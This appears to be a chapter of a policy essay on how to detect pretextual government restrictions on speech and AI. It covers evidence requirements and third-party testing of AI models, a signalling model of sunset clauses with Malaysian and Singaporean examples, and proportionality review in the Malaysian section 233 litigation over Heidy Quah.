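The *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments in its January 2025 edition. Those that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, while those that wait may leave society unprepared or act too late to reduce the risk. The report discussed partial solutions, such as rules that trigger particular safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, or that require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Triggers also help guard against pretexts, because officials who have to say in advance which test result will lead to which restriction commit themselves before they know whose model will produce it.

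Anthropic followed a similar sequence. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but couldn't tell what form they would take. It feared that early laws would create pointless duties and miss the real dangers, so in 2025 it backed transparency laws, partly to gather evidence for more precise ones. He now thinks the evidence is sufficient, and cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to threaten cybersecurity. The sequence is sensible, but Amodei leads a company that would be subject to the rules, so regulators shouldn't rely on his judgment of when the evidence is good enough.

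Mark and Scher want governments to act before AI causes a disaster comparable to the 1956 aircraft collision over the Grand Canyon, which led the United States to create its aviation regulator. But under American law, the government could impose secrecy orders on AI research, one policy they discuss, only if it showed that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They expect courts to be more lenient towards licensing a model's release, because a licensing scheme can include procedural safeguards. The stricter requirement would stop many pretexts, but it could also stop an honest official who had good reason to fear a paper but couldn't prove what readers would do with it.

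### Secret, commissioned and selective evidence

A government can also satisfy an evidence requirement insincerely, most easily by saying that the evidence is secret. Officials have good reason not to publish a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, but an official who has no evidence can give the same reason. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, thought the public might never learn the true reason for the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Besides the bypass and the quarrel with the Pentagon, he mentioned a third explanation, that Anthropic had shared a model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

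James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a foreign policy institute, argued that if intelligence agencies had evidence of the danger, the government should have released some of it. Lewis also thought the danger was overstated, but the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on that. Officials could describe the type of harm, the test they ran and the result without explaining how to repeat it.

A judge who read the full file in private before an order took effect, or within a day or two afterward in an emergency, could at least see whether the evidence existed when officials acted. The judge would need an independent expert with a security clearance to assess whether the evidence was sound, because a judge who hears only the government's experts will probably believe them.

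Commissioned evidence is harder to dismiss because it exists and may be public, but officials who already know what they want can choose an adviser who agrees with them, ask a narrow question, or send a report back until its conclusion changes. Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo after Pete Hegseth announced the result. But honest agencies also commission research, and a hurried one may write up its reasons late, so government funding is almost no evidence against a study.

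Drafts are more revealing. Canada could point to Australia's change of mind only because officials had put the earlier recommendation in writing. One of the panel's own experts called the 1995 draft "a more useful document" because it evaluated the data, whereas the final version gave more weight to what was unknown. Officials who learn from this will withhold their first drafts, so an evidence requirement should cover drafts and the instructions officials gave their experts.

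Selective evidence is the hardest to detect because all of it can be true. In the invented election, an office that perfectly documented Finch's two errors would meet any ordinary evidence requirement, even if it ignored the forty errors made by Finch's rival.

The consistency test in trade law addresses this directly. An AI regulator could adopt it by running the same test on every comparable model and explaining any difference in treatment. The dispute would then be over which models are comparable. In the hormones case, the panel compared hormones that farmers add to cattle with those that occur naturally in food, and the Appellate Body rejected the comparison. An official determined to single out one company could similarly insist that the company's model was unlike any other. The salmon ruling suggests a workable answer, which is to treat two models as comparable if the same attack gets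 the same dangerous help from both.

A small agency may still have an honest reason to begin with the most capable model. Its choice would start to look like selective enforcement only if it never moved on to the others.

### Who would do the testing

Amodei's essay proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the risk was unacceptable "in light of third-party assessment". Amodei wants to limit this power to those four risks and add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

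Allowing only four risks would exclude the most suspicious kind of clause, one that protects the state's reputation. It would be less effective against an official who falsely cites a permitted risk, as some people suspect happened in June, when the stated danger was to cybersecurity.

Much also depends on how closely the words "in light of" bind the government to the testers' findings. If the government could block a model that the testers had cleared, the assessment would be little more than advice. Officials could also excuse a friendly company whose model had failed, and its rivals would have no order to challenge. A law could address both problems by requiring the government to publish its reasons whenever it departs from the testers' findings, and by letting competitors contest an exemption.

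The testers also need protection. Amodei suggests that the testing be done by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could pressure an agency's staff or threaten to withdraw a private tester's authorisation. Developers who choose and pay their testers may look for a lenient one. Assigning testers at random from an approved list would make both kinds of pressure harder to apply.

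Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* then compared Anthropic to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic competitor could enter the market. The computing threshold would spare small developers, but a well-funded newcomer or a company that gives its models away would face the same testing costs with less revenue, which is a reason to keep the tests cheap and the standards public.

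Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, raised a more practical objection in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Commercial pressure could easily cause testing just before a release to be rushed, and such testing would miss models that companies use internally, which staff could misuse or adversaries steal. Toner would rather assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps quarterly. A fixed schedule would also make pretexts easier to spot, because officials couldn't choose to start testing a company the week after it criticised them, and they would already have results for its rivals.

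Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and to hand over evidence such as code and training data on request. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

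The bill's testing program would give an honest regulator much of the evidence it now lacks. Developers would have to participate before deploying a model but would not have to pass, so officials would have less room to invent a failure. But the bill provides for classified testing, so a developer could know its own results without knowing its competitors'. Publishing comparable scores for every model, while keeping the attack methods secret, would let a company show that officials had punished it for a weakness they tolerated in competitors' models.

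## Whether sunset clauses detect pretext

A *sunset clause* ends a restriction on a set date unless the government renews it. Supporters often present one as proof of good faith, since a government with a hidden purpose would presumably not agree to give up its power. Nur Jazlan Mohamed, then Malaysia's deputy home minister, made this argument in April 2017 when defending a police power to detain people for 28 days without charge. The power lapsed every five years unless Parliament extended it, and if the government had wanted to keep detaining people, he said, "we would not have this sunset clause". Carvalho, Sivanandam and colleagues (2017), in *Malaysia extends anti-terrorism law for another 5 years*, report that he was then asking for another five years and won the vote that night.

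### A signalling model

An action can reveal hidden motives if it costs people with bad motives more than people with good ones. Economists call such an action a signal. To see when a sunset clause is one, suppose there are two types of government. The sincere type wants a power only to deal with a danger. The pretextual type wants it for an ulterior purpose, and still wants it after the danger has faded. Three quantities determine what each type does:

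- *B* is what keeping the power for another term is worth to the government.
- *C* is what renewal costs it in bad press, parliamentary time and concessions to wavering members.
- *G* is what it gains at the outset by offering the clause, such as easier passage of the law.

When the clause expires, a government renews the power if *B* is greater than *C*. The clause therefore costs it either *C*, because it pays to renew, or *B*, because it lets the power go, whichever is smaller. It will offer the clause only if

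*G* > the smaller of *B* and *C*

Once the danger has faded, *B* is small for a sincere government and large for a pretextual one. The two types act differently at expiry only if *C* lies between these two values of *B*. They act differently at the outset only if *G* lies between the sincere government's loss and the pretextual government's loss.

In the invented example below, the power is still worth 2 to the sincere government after the danger has faded, because it is occasionally convenient, and 10 to the pretextual one. Either government gains 4 by offering a sunset clause.

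| | Secure majority (*C* = 1) | Narrow majority (*C* = 6) | Hostile parliament (*C* = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere government's loss from the clause | 1, so it offers one | 2, so it offers one | 2, so it offers one |
| Pretextual government's loss from the clause | 1, so it offers one | 6, so it refuses | 10, so it refuses |
| Sincere government at expiry | Renews | Lets the power lapse | Lets the power lapse |
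| Pretextual government at expiry, if it has a clause | Renews | Renews | Lets the power lapse |

Nur Jazlan's argument works in the second and third columns but fails in the first, where renewal is so easy that both governments offer the clause and then renew the power.

Renewal is weaker evidence of pretext when the danger is likely to last, even if the majority is narrow. Suppose the power is worth 20 to a sincere government while the danger continues, which is enough for that government to renew it. If the danger lasts in 70% of cases, sincere governments renew 70% of the time and pretextual ones always do, so renewal is only about 1.4 times as likely under a pretextual government as under a sincere one. If the danger lasts in 10% of cases, renewal is 10 times as likely.

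A government acting on a pretext may also have its own reasons to accept a sunset clause. If it has only an even chance of still being in office at expiry, its expected loss under a narrow majority falls from 6 to 3, and it offers the clause after all. It may even welcome the clause, which could keep its successors from using the restriction. Some ulterior purposes also require only a short restriction. The minister who wanted the invented chatbot Finch offline during a campaign nine months away could happily accept a rule that expired after a year.

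### Malaysia's two fake news laws

Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act may have had a short-lived purpose of that kind. The lower house passed it on 2 April 2018 and the government gazetted it on 11 April, less than a month before a general election (Malay Mail, 2018). The government lost to Pakatan Harapan, a coalition that had promised to amend or abolish the Act. Because the Act had no expiry date, the coalition had to repeal it.

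Repeal took 16 months from the first vote. The lower house passed a repeal bill on 16 August 2018, but the Senate, where the former government's side still had more votes, rejected it on 12 September. Access Now's *Malaysia’s dangerous “fake news” law is still on the books* gives the vote as 28 to 21, with three abstentions. This was the first time the Senate had rejected a bill, and it delayed repeal by a year. The lower house voted for repeal again on 9 October 2019, by 93 to 53 according to Malay Mail's 2019 report. The Senate agreed on 19 December, according to Bernama's *Dewan Negara passes repeal of Anti-Fake News Act* (2019), though some accounts date the repeal to the October vote.

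A sunset clause would have helped here without revealing anyone's motives. If the Act had needed both houses' approval to continue, either house could have ended it at the next deadline. Under the ordinary rules, 28 senators kept it in force for another 15 months.

In March 2021 a different government brought similar offences back by emergency ordinance, while Parliament was suspended because of COVID-19. ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2021) says the ordinance repeated key provisions of the 2018 Act almost word for word and used the pandemic as a pretext. The copying is only modest evidence of pretext, since a government in a hurry will reuse existing text. The scope of the offence is more suspicious, because it covered false news about the emergency proclamation as well as the disease. False news about the proclamation poses no direct risk of infection, although a rumour about a curfew might cause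 panic. By June police had opened at least 21 investigations and prosecutors had charged at least two people.

On the day the ordinance took effect, the law minister, Takiyuddin Hassan, told reporters that it would "only last as long as the Emergency lasts", according to Malay Mail (2021). This was weak evidence of good faith, because Malaysia's constitution already ends every emergency ordinance within six months of the emergency's end, whatever the government's motives.

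The emergency expired on 1 August 2021, but the government took two months to explain which ordinances were still in force. The cabinet had advised the king to revoke them all in July, but the process wasn't finished when the emergency ended and he lost the power to revoke them. In a written reply that Malay Mail reported on 1 October, a minister said the ordinances could remain in force until February 2022, except for provisions expressly limited to the emergency. Takiyuddin had said the fake news ordinance contained such a limit, and if he was right, its offences lapsed after less than five months.

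Parliament annulled the ordinance anyway, along with six others. The lower house voted on 25 October, according to Bernama (2021), and the Senate agreed in December, unanimously according to The Sun. By then the prime minister who had issued the ordinance was out of office. His successors also gave up little by annulling it, because prosecutors could still charge people over false posts under older laws, including section 233 of the communications law. Letting a restriction lapse is a sign of good faith only if the government loses a power it can't easily replace.

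### Renewing 28-day detention

The power that Nur Jazlan defended comes from Malaysia's Security Offences (Special Measures) Act 2012, known as SOSMA. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Detention Laws in Malaysia* explains that both houses must pass a resolution every five years to keep it. The power took effect on 31 July 2012, so the first two deadlines fell in 2017 and 2022. These are the lower house's votes:

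| Date | Motion | For | Against | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2017 | Extend the power to 2022 | 93 | 77 | Not reported |
| 23 March 2022 | Extend the power to 2027 | 84 or 85 | 86 | 50 or 49 |
| 20 July 2022 | Cancel the March decision | 105 | 83 | 32 |
| 26 July 2022 | Extend the power to 2027 | 111 | 88 | 21 |

In March 2022, the Dewan Rakyat rejected a motion to extend subsection 4(5) of SOSMA. Bernama's *Motion to extend subsection 4(5) of SOSMA not approved by Dewan Rakyat* (2022), published that evening, gives 84 votes in favour, while Chan (2022), in *Dewan Rakyat extends Sosma’s controversial clause till 2027*, gives 85. The Malaysian Bar welcomed the result and announced that police would lose their power under the subsection after 31 July.

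The 28-day detention power did not lapse. The Star (2022) explains that a defeated motion normally can't return for a year, but the house can revoke its own decision. It did so on 20 July and passed the extension six days later. Compared with March, two more members opposed the extension, at least 26 more supported it, and about 28 fewer stayed away. The government seems to have won by getting its members to turn up rather than by persuading its opponents. Malaysiakini's *Senate approves extension of Sosma subsection for 28-day detention* reports that the Senate then approved the extension by voice vote in a special sitting.

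In terms of the model, renewal had become harder for one afternoon, and four months later the government found that it could do what renewal required. That shows how much it valued the power but not why, because either a government that feared terrorist attacks or one that liked being able to lock up activists would have tried again.

How police used the power is better evidence. Carvalho and colleagues note that police held Maria Chin Abdullah, who led the electoral reform movement Bersih, for 11 days in November 2016. By the 2022 debate she was an opposition member of parliament. Human Rights Watch (2017) accused the authorities of repeatedly using the law to detain outspoken activists. Nur Jazlan replied that of 989 people detained since 2012, courts had sentenced 502, 139 were on trial and 376 had gone free. Those figures total 1,017, so some people may have been counted twice. But if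 roughly half the detainees were later convicted, police were using the power on many real suspects, and the motives behind the law were most likely mixed.

The test due by 31 July 2027 is more interesting because Anwar Ibrahim, the prime minister since November 2022, opposed SOSMA while he was in opposition. Lim Guan Eng, a senior politician in his coalition, complained in The Vibes that the government had still not amended the law more than three years after promising to, and described the nine-day detention of a 16-year-old girl. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended reviewing the 28-day period and the law's definitions of terrorism and organised crime (The Star, *PSSC calls to review Sosma detention and offences*, 2025). The home minister wrote in January 2026 that an amendment bill was in its final review (Newswav, *Amendments to Security Offences Act poised for Parliamentary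 debate, Home Minister confirms*, 2026). By August he was saying that the law's direction needed careful study (Astro Awani, *Hala tuju SOSMA, isu pelarian perlu diperhalusi*, 2026).

If Anwar's government renews the power unchanged, critics will say it objected to the power only while others held it. It may instead have learned in office about threats it couldn't see before. Publishing what changed its mind, as far as it safely could, would help people judge which explanation is right.

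### Singapore's declared online locations

Some measures under Singapore's POFMA expire automatically. A minister can make a site a "declared online location", with a warning to its readers, for a limited period. Correction orders do not expire automatically. The POFMA Office counts 27 declared online locations up to 1 July 2026. Sixteen had expired (four in 2022, nine in 2025 and three in 2026) and 11 had not.

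Ministers released at most 13 of the 16 locations from restrictions, because at least three of the nine expiries in 2025 were renewals in practice. The first declaration against The Online Citizen, a critical news site, ran from July 2023 to July 2025 and covered its website and its Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn pages. On 11 June 2025, almost six weeks before that declaration ended, the digital ministry (MDDI) adopted a new one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*. An MDDI statement confirms that both declarations covered the website and the Facebook and Twitter (now X) pages. The office doesn't publish a count of renewals, so the number released could be lower.

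*The Straits Times* reported that two more websites linked to The Online Citizen would also have to carry the warning from 1 July 2026 (Hamzah, 2026). The declarations covering them last until 30 June 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert.

A declaration can be renewed only if the site has again been subject to directions over three recent falsehoods, so a vote alone is not enough. This does limit ministers, since the declaration would lapse if the site stopped publishing falsehoods. But ministers issue those directions, so a renewal is no better evidence of their motives than the directions are.

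### How often governments renew

Little research addresses whether sunset clauses detect pretext. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, complained of a lack of empirical studies, and the introduction to a comparative report by Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) says that sunset clauses have rarely been studied seriously. There seems to be no reliable international figure for how often they are renewed.

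The COVID-19 laws might have provided a test of whether sunset clauses detect pretext. According to the list in Bradshaw and colleagues, 17 countries passed misinformation laws specific to the pandemic in 2020, and only Bolivia had repealed its law by 2022. Across all 80 countries with new misinformation laws since 2010, they found just two repeals, in Bolivia and Malaysia. But they didn't track laws that lapsed, so their count doesn't distinguish an emergency decree that may have expired with the emergency from an amendment to a criminal code that stayed in force. The other 16 countries could include many whose governments let their laws lapse as promised.

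Counter-terrorism laws have a longer history, but the available counts mostly measure how often legislators include a sunset clause. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found only two federal anti-terrorism laws with one. A study cited by the University of Birmingham found that a third of 88 binding counter-terrorism measures adopted by the European Union between 2001 and 2013 had no formal review clause.

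Governments have tended to keep these powers when the deadlines arrived. One of the Australian laws, initially due to expire after three years, let the security agency ASIO question and detain people. The opposition leader described those three years as a "test run", according to AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016), but the regime was still in force 13 years later. Surveillance powers in the United States Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, according to a short history in Prospect, and in 2006 Congress made most of them permanent. Three American surveillance powers did expire in March 2020 because politicians couldn't agree on a renewal, though investigators could still use them in cases they had already begun.

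British renewals of anti-terrorism powers were often quick. PSA Parliaments (2016), a blog by scholars of parliament, found that the House of Commons typically limited the debates to ninety minutes and that few members attended. Those who did spent much of the debate complaining about how short it was. One renewal in 2016 went without a debate by the whole House.

These examples suggest that *C* is often low, but they don't show that the governments were insincere. A government that sincerely feared another attack would also have renewed its powers, because terrorism continued. According to the University of Birmingham, 10,900 attacks worldwide killed more than 26,400 people in 2017.

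There is also evidence that *G* can be high. Molloy and colleagues note that a sunset clause can help a controversial law pass by reassuring critics that they can reopen the argument later. McGarrity and colleagues describe the objection that such a clause is a "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad laws through parliament. If the clause wins enough votes, a government acting on a pretext will offer one even when it expects renewal to be difficult. In the example above, raising *G* from 4 to 7 would be enough for it to do so under a narrow majority.

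Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses restore some of the balance between Congress and the president. This is a better reason to want them, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that a sunset could have reduced many of the problems with the 2001 and 2002 laws that authorised American military force. Congress can end a law that has no expiry date only by passing a repeal, which a president can veto, whereas a president who wants to keep an expiring law needs Congress to renew it.

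### Adding a duty to show evidence

An expiry date forces legislators to vote on renewal, but they can do so without learning anything. In *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, De Vries and Molloy conclude from experience with terrorism laws that sunset clauses may restore accountability only if the review is thorough and based on evidence.

Suppose the government in the model must publish fresh evidence of the danger before it can renew the power. This is easy while the danger is real, but once the danger has faded, producing a convincing case adds 5 to the cost of renewal. Even a government with a secure majority then faces a total cost of 6, the same as under a narrow majority, and the two types again act differently. A sincere government lets the power lapse, while a pretextual one manufactures a case that outsiders have a chance to expose.

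The evidence has to concern the power itself. Neither proof that terrorism exists nor Nur Jazlan's totals show that police need to hold suspects for 28 days. A useful renewal report on SOSMA would include how many suspects police held for more than, say, two weeks, what they learned after that point, and whether a magistrate could have approved each extension. It would also list the detainees whom police never charged, with enough detail for a committee to notice if many were activists.

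Even this wouldn't catch every pretext. When the danger is real and lasting, a government using it as a pretext can honestly prove that it exists and keep using the power against its critics. Only the record of whom the government used the power against could reveal that.

### The cost to sincere AI rules

Some AI risks may last for decades. People are unlikely to lose interest in making fake nudes of their classmates, and a model that could help someone build a biological weapon will be no safer in five years. A sincere government would want to renew rules against these harms at every deadline, so renewal wouldn't show whether a government's safety reasons were genuine, and each vote could end a rule that is still needed.

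A rule with a 90% chance of surviving each five-yearly vote has only a 66% chance of surviving four of them. It might lose a vote because its opponents had won the argument, or because fifty members were absent, as in Malaysia. Companies would also have less reason to spend money on complying if they thought the rule might soon lapse.

A short lapse could do permanent harm. If a licensing law for releasing model weights expired for a month, a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model then, and no later law could recall the copies. Detention powers are different because police can begin using them again the day after Parliament restores them.

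There is still a good argument for revisiting AI rules often, because a threshold based on computing power may soon cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. But legislators can require a regulator to review the threshold every year and publish its evidence, while keeping the old rule in force until a new one replaces it.

Expiry dates make more sense for emergency orders against a particular developer, where officials have the most room to punish a company and the least time to gather evidence. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was fully lifted after 19 days. If such orders lapsed after 14 days unless a judge had seen evidence of a continuing danger, Commerce would have had to justify keeping any part of this one for the last five days. The law would also have to stop officials from issuing an identical order on the fifteenth day, for example by requiring evidence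 they didn't have when they issued the first.

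## Whether proportionality tests detect pretext

An emergency order that lapses after 14 days can still go far beyond what the danger requires. Many courts check for this with a *proportionality test*, which compares a restriction with its stated aim step by step. The test wasn't designed to detect pretexts. Judges ask whether the stated aim could justify the measure, whereas under the European court's predominant purpose test they ask what the government mainly wanted. But a government with a hidden aim should find the comparison awkward, because it has to use the stated aim to defend a measure it chose for another purpose.

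### The four steps

The best-known version comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 1986 decision in R v Oakes. Police had caught David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil and about $600 in cash. Under Canadian law, once a court found that he possessed the drug, he had to prove that he didn't intend to sell it. The judges required the government to justify this exception to the presumption of innocence, and asked four questions:

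1. Proper aim: is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Suitability: is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. No milder means: does the measure limit the right as little as possible?
4. Fair balance: is the aim worth the harm the measure does?

Fighting the drug trade was clearly a proper aim, but the law failed at the second step because having a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of a plan to sell it. Parliament had wanted to catch traffickers and had written a bad rule, and the judges didn't accuse it of a hidden purpose.

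The first step can expose a pretext if the government's account of its aim changes. In 1985 the same court struck down a 1906 law that closed shops on Sundays. Its defenders said it gave workers a common day of rest, but the judges held that Parliament had passed it to enforce the Christian Sabbath, and that a law's purpose doesn't change over time. Few laws fail this way, since most governments can name a respectable aim from the start and stick to it.

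A poor fit at the second step is more suspicious, especially when a measure ignores much of the danger it is supposed to address. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial if they couldn't deport them. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found this disproportionate. The power didn't cover British suspects, some of whom were also dangerous, and it let foreign suspects go free if another country would take them. The poor fit more likely arose because ministers used immigration law, the quickest tool they had, than because they weren't really worried about terrorism.

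The third step is most informative about motive when someone proposed a milder measure before the decision and officials rejected it without giving a reason. But officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster also tend to choose the harsher option, so many of the measures that fail this step are overcautious rather than pretextual. The fourth step is the least informative about motive, because two honest people can agree on every fact about an election rule and still disagree about how much satire they would give up for it.

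### Section 233 and Heidy Quah

Malaysian courts have recently disagreed about how to judge section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. Until February 2025, the section made it a crime to send an obscene, indecent, false, menacing or offensive message online if the sender meant to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. The maximum penalty was a year in prison, a fine of 50,000 ringgit (about $12,000), or both.

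On 5 June 2020 Heidy Quah, a refugee rights activist, wrote on Facebook that COVID-19 was spreading in an immigration detention centre because of cramped conditions and poor precautions. Almost 14 months later, prosecutors charged her with posting offensive comments with intent to annoy. The Malaysian Court of Appeal's *Broad Grounds of Judgment* records that a lower court found the charge defective in April 2022 and discharged her without acquitting her, which left prosecutors free to charge her again. She had already sued to have the words "offensive" and "annoy" struck from the law. The government argued that she had no standing because prosecutors had since closed her file, but the judges replied that nothing stopped prosecutors from reopening it.

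Officials have used the section for much more than criticism of the government. According to Bernama, the communications regulator investigated 3,077 cases under it between 2009 and June 2024, and 151 of them ended in prosecution. A deputy minister gave Parliament this breakdown:

| Type of content | Prosecuted | Offered a fine instead | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 72 | 15 | 18 |
| Indecent | 3 | 0 | 3 |
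| False | 25 | 4 | 51 |
| Threatening | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Offensive | 48 | 22 | 25 |

About two-thirds of the prosecutions therefore relied on words that Quah didn't challenge. If prosecutors' priority was to keep people safe, it is odd that they took 48 offensive messages to court but only three threatening ones. They may instead have used the Penal Code to charge people who made threats.

The regulator also did not investigate most complaints from ordinary victims. Free Malaysia Today's *Only 6% of 15,000 online harassment complaints probed since 2016* (2021) reports that it investigated 963 of 15,238 complaints about bullying, threats, sexual harassment and similar abuse between 2016 and September 2021. Many may have been too weak to pursue. A useful comparison would be the share of complaints about insults to officials that the regulator investigated over the same years.

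The totals don't show how many of the 48 "offensive" cases involved critics of the government. ARTICLE 19's *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision in Heidy Quah* lists recent targets of the section, including satirists, artists, a book editor, organisers of LGBTQI+ events and young people campaigning about university admissions. Campaigners chose these examples, as they did for the Kenyan arrests, but an earlier communications minister, Gobind Singh Deo, also acknowledged the problem. Malaysiakini's *Complaints made during CMA moratorium investigated under other laws* reports that he announced a pause in enforcement and said he wanted to amend the section to prevent abuse and remove its "draconian" elements.

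### The Court of Appeal's reasoning

Malaysia's constitution lets Parliament restrict speech for a list of purposes, and the two sides in the Court of Appeal agreed that only public order was relevant. In August 2025 three judges struck out "offensive" and "annoy" from section 233. They borrowed an Indian distinction between *law and order*, which any crime disturbs, and *public order*, which a crime disturbs only if it upsets the life of a community. A stabbing normally disturbs only law and order, but it can threaten public order in a town where two communities are close to fighting. Under section 233, one annoying message to one person was enough for a conviction, and prosecutors didn't have to show any risk of wider trouble.

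The judges then applied a three-step version of the proportionality test, which Malaysian courts took from a 1998 ruling of the Privy Council in London. They inferred from the text that the section was meant to "regulate the civility of the discourse over the internet".

- They held that this wasn't a proper aim, because rudeness doesn't injure society enough to justify policing it.
- They found no rational connection either, because people in a country of many races and religions don't share a standard of what is offensive.
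- They held that the restriction went too far. Other offences already covered false and menacing messages, and a year in prison was too much for annoying someone. Truth was no defence, so a person could win a civil defamation case and go to prison for the same words.

They came closest to alleging a pretext when they wrote that, without an objective standard, regulating civility becomes "a euphemism for policing and censorship". That describes what the law allows officials to do and doesn't address what Parliament wanted in 1998. They also quoted an earlier ruling that called part of a law on public assemblies a "disguised prohibition", which meant a limit so severe that it amounted to a ban. In trade law, a "disguised restriction" is much closer to an accusation of bad faith.

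The judges reasoned too quickly when they wrote that one offended "victim" was enough to send someone to jail, because the section also required an intent to annoy. A scientist who upset a reader with an accurate article would not normally have had that intent.

### The Federal Court's reasoning

The government appealed to the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest. It now argued that the section served morality as well as public order, according to Malay Mail. Lawyers often add arguments on appeal, so the new argument is weak evidence about motives, but it gave the judges a second permitted purpose to consider.

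On 6 February 2026 five judges unanimously restored both words. In the summary that ARTICLE 19 quotes, they described the aim as "providing a safe online environment" and protecting people and communities from harm. According to Malay Mail, they said the section should cover messages such as those that demean a racial group, attacks on the constitutional role of Malaysia's monarchy, and repeated abuse that escalates into urging someone to harm themselves.

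The judges also held that free speech doesn't include communication intended to cause harm, so a law against it doesn't infringe the right. Under that reasoning, the government doesn't have to show that it tried anything milder or that the penalty is fair. ARTICLE 19 objects most strongly to this part of the ruling, arguing that the constitution protects speech first and then lists the grounds for restricting it, so the state must justify each restriction.

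The Federal Court *read down* the section, which means it gave the broad wording a narrower meaning so that the section could remain valid. In their summary of the full judgment, *S.233(1)(a) of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998*, the lawyers Kumar and Ng write that prosecutors must now show that the sender's dominant purpose was to cause real emotional distress or psychological harm. They can't infer this from the message alone. Someone who wrote for a legitimate purpose, such as politics, education or satire, has committed no offence, however offensive the message.

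By that standard Quah was plainly innocent. Justice Nallini Pathmanathan, who delivered the judgment, called the charge "baseless" (The Star, *Two words reinstated in Act*, 2026).

Both courts considered the same statute and Facebook post, and both thought prosecutors were wrong to charge her. They disagreed about the law largely because they described its aim differently. A ban on annoying people looks excessive as a way to keep the internet polite, but more reasonable as a way to stop someone from hounding a teenager towards suicide. Neither description is obviously wrong, because the same sentence of the statute contains "annoy", which fits politeness, and "threaten" and "harass", which fit safety. A government that wants to defend a pretext therefore has a strong reason to describe its aim as broadly and attractively as it can. Judges can resist this by asking which aim each word serves.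 They should require "offensive" and "annoy" to contribute something to safety that "menacing" and "harass" don't already provide.

### A valid law and a baseless charge

Nallini also said that Quah's prosecution and the validity of the two words were separate issues, according to Scoop's *Section 233 of CMA serves purpose in multiracial society*. That is sound, since a bad charge doesn't make a law invalid. But neither issue required the judges to find out why prosecutors had charged her.

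The charge is better evidence of an ulterior purpose than anything in the section's wording. Quah had criticised a government department, her post read as a plea for help, and prosecutors took more than a year to decide that it was a crime. They might have misread a loosely drafted section, or they might have wanted to discourage people from writing about detention centres. The file showing who asked for the charge and what reasons they gave would help distinguish these explanations.

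Malaysian judges can already review such decisions for proportionality. The Court of Appeal quoted an earlier Federal Court ruling that proportionality applies to executive acts as well as statutes. Prosecuting Quah would have done badly at every step of the test after the first. It did nothing to make the internet safer, and if her facts were wrong, the immigration department could have corrected them publicly. But courts are usually reluctant to second-guess prosecutors, and a defendant would rather win on the simplest ground available than spend years proving a motive.

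Quah's lawyers welcomed the ruling, Ida Lim reported for Malay Mail. Malik Imtiaz Sarwar called it "pivotal" because prosecutors could no longer rely on their own opinion of what was offensive. His colleague New Sin Yew expected prosecutors to review pending cases. Quah said "a single post is no longer enough". New also thought the messages had to be repeated, but Kumar and Ng don't list repetition among the elements of the offence, and the court didn't mention it in its example of racial abuse.

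The Centre for Independent Journalism's *Alarm over reinstatement of ‘offensive’ and ‘annoy’ in Malaysia’s internet law* argues the opposite, that the ruling leaves officials free to choose their targets. ARTICLE 19 adds that the court protected political views but made exceptions for race, religion and royalty, which are among the main subjects of Malaysian politics. Both groups want Parliament to repeal the section. Parliament has instead narrowed "offensive" to "grossly offensive" and raised the maximum penalty to two years in prison and a fine of 500,000 ringgit. Imtiaz says the Federal Court's narrower reading also applies to the new wording.

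The two sides disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The lawyers are right that a defendant now has a much better argument in court, but an investigation can still frighten people even if the case never reaches a judge, as the campaigners say. Only about 5% of the regulator's investigations up to 2024 led to a prosecution. The Federal Court also told the attorney general to issue guidelines on when to bring charges, which could narrow the gap, particularly if they also covered when to open an investigation.

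An early test came during a state election in July 2026. The Star's *Independent candidate in Negri polls to be charged over social media post* (2026) reported that Islah Wahyudi Zainudin, an independent candidate, was expected to be charged under the same Act. The regulator had objected to an Instagram post that allegedly touched on race, religion or royalty. Malaysiakini's *MCMC issues charge notice to N Sembilan candidate over alleged 3R Instagram* (2026) reported that the post also asked why places had names in English rather than Malay. A candidate's complaint about language is political speech, and it may also offend other ethnic groups. Under the Federal Court's reading of section 233, the result would depend on whether his main purpose was to cause distress or to win votes.

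### Two chatbot rules

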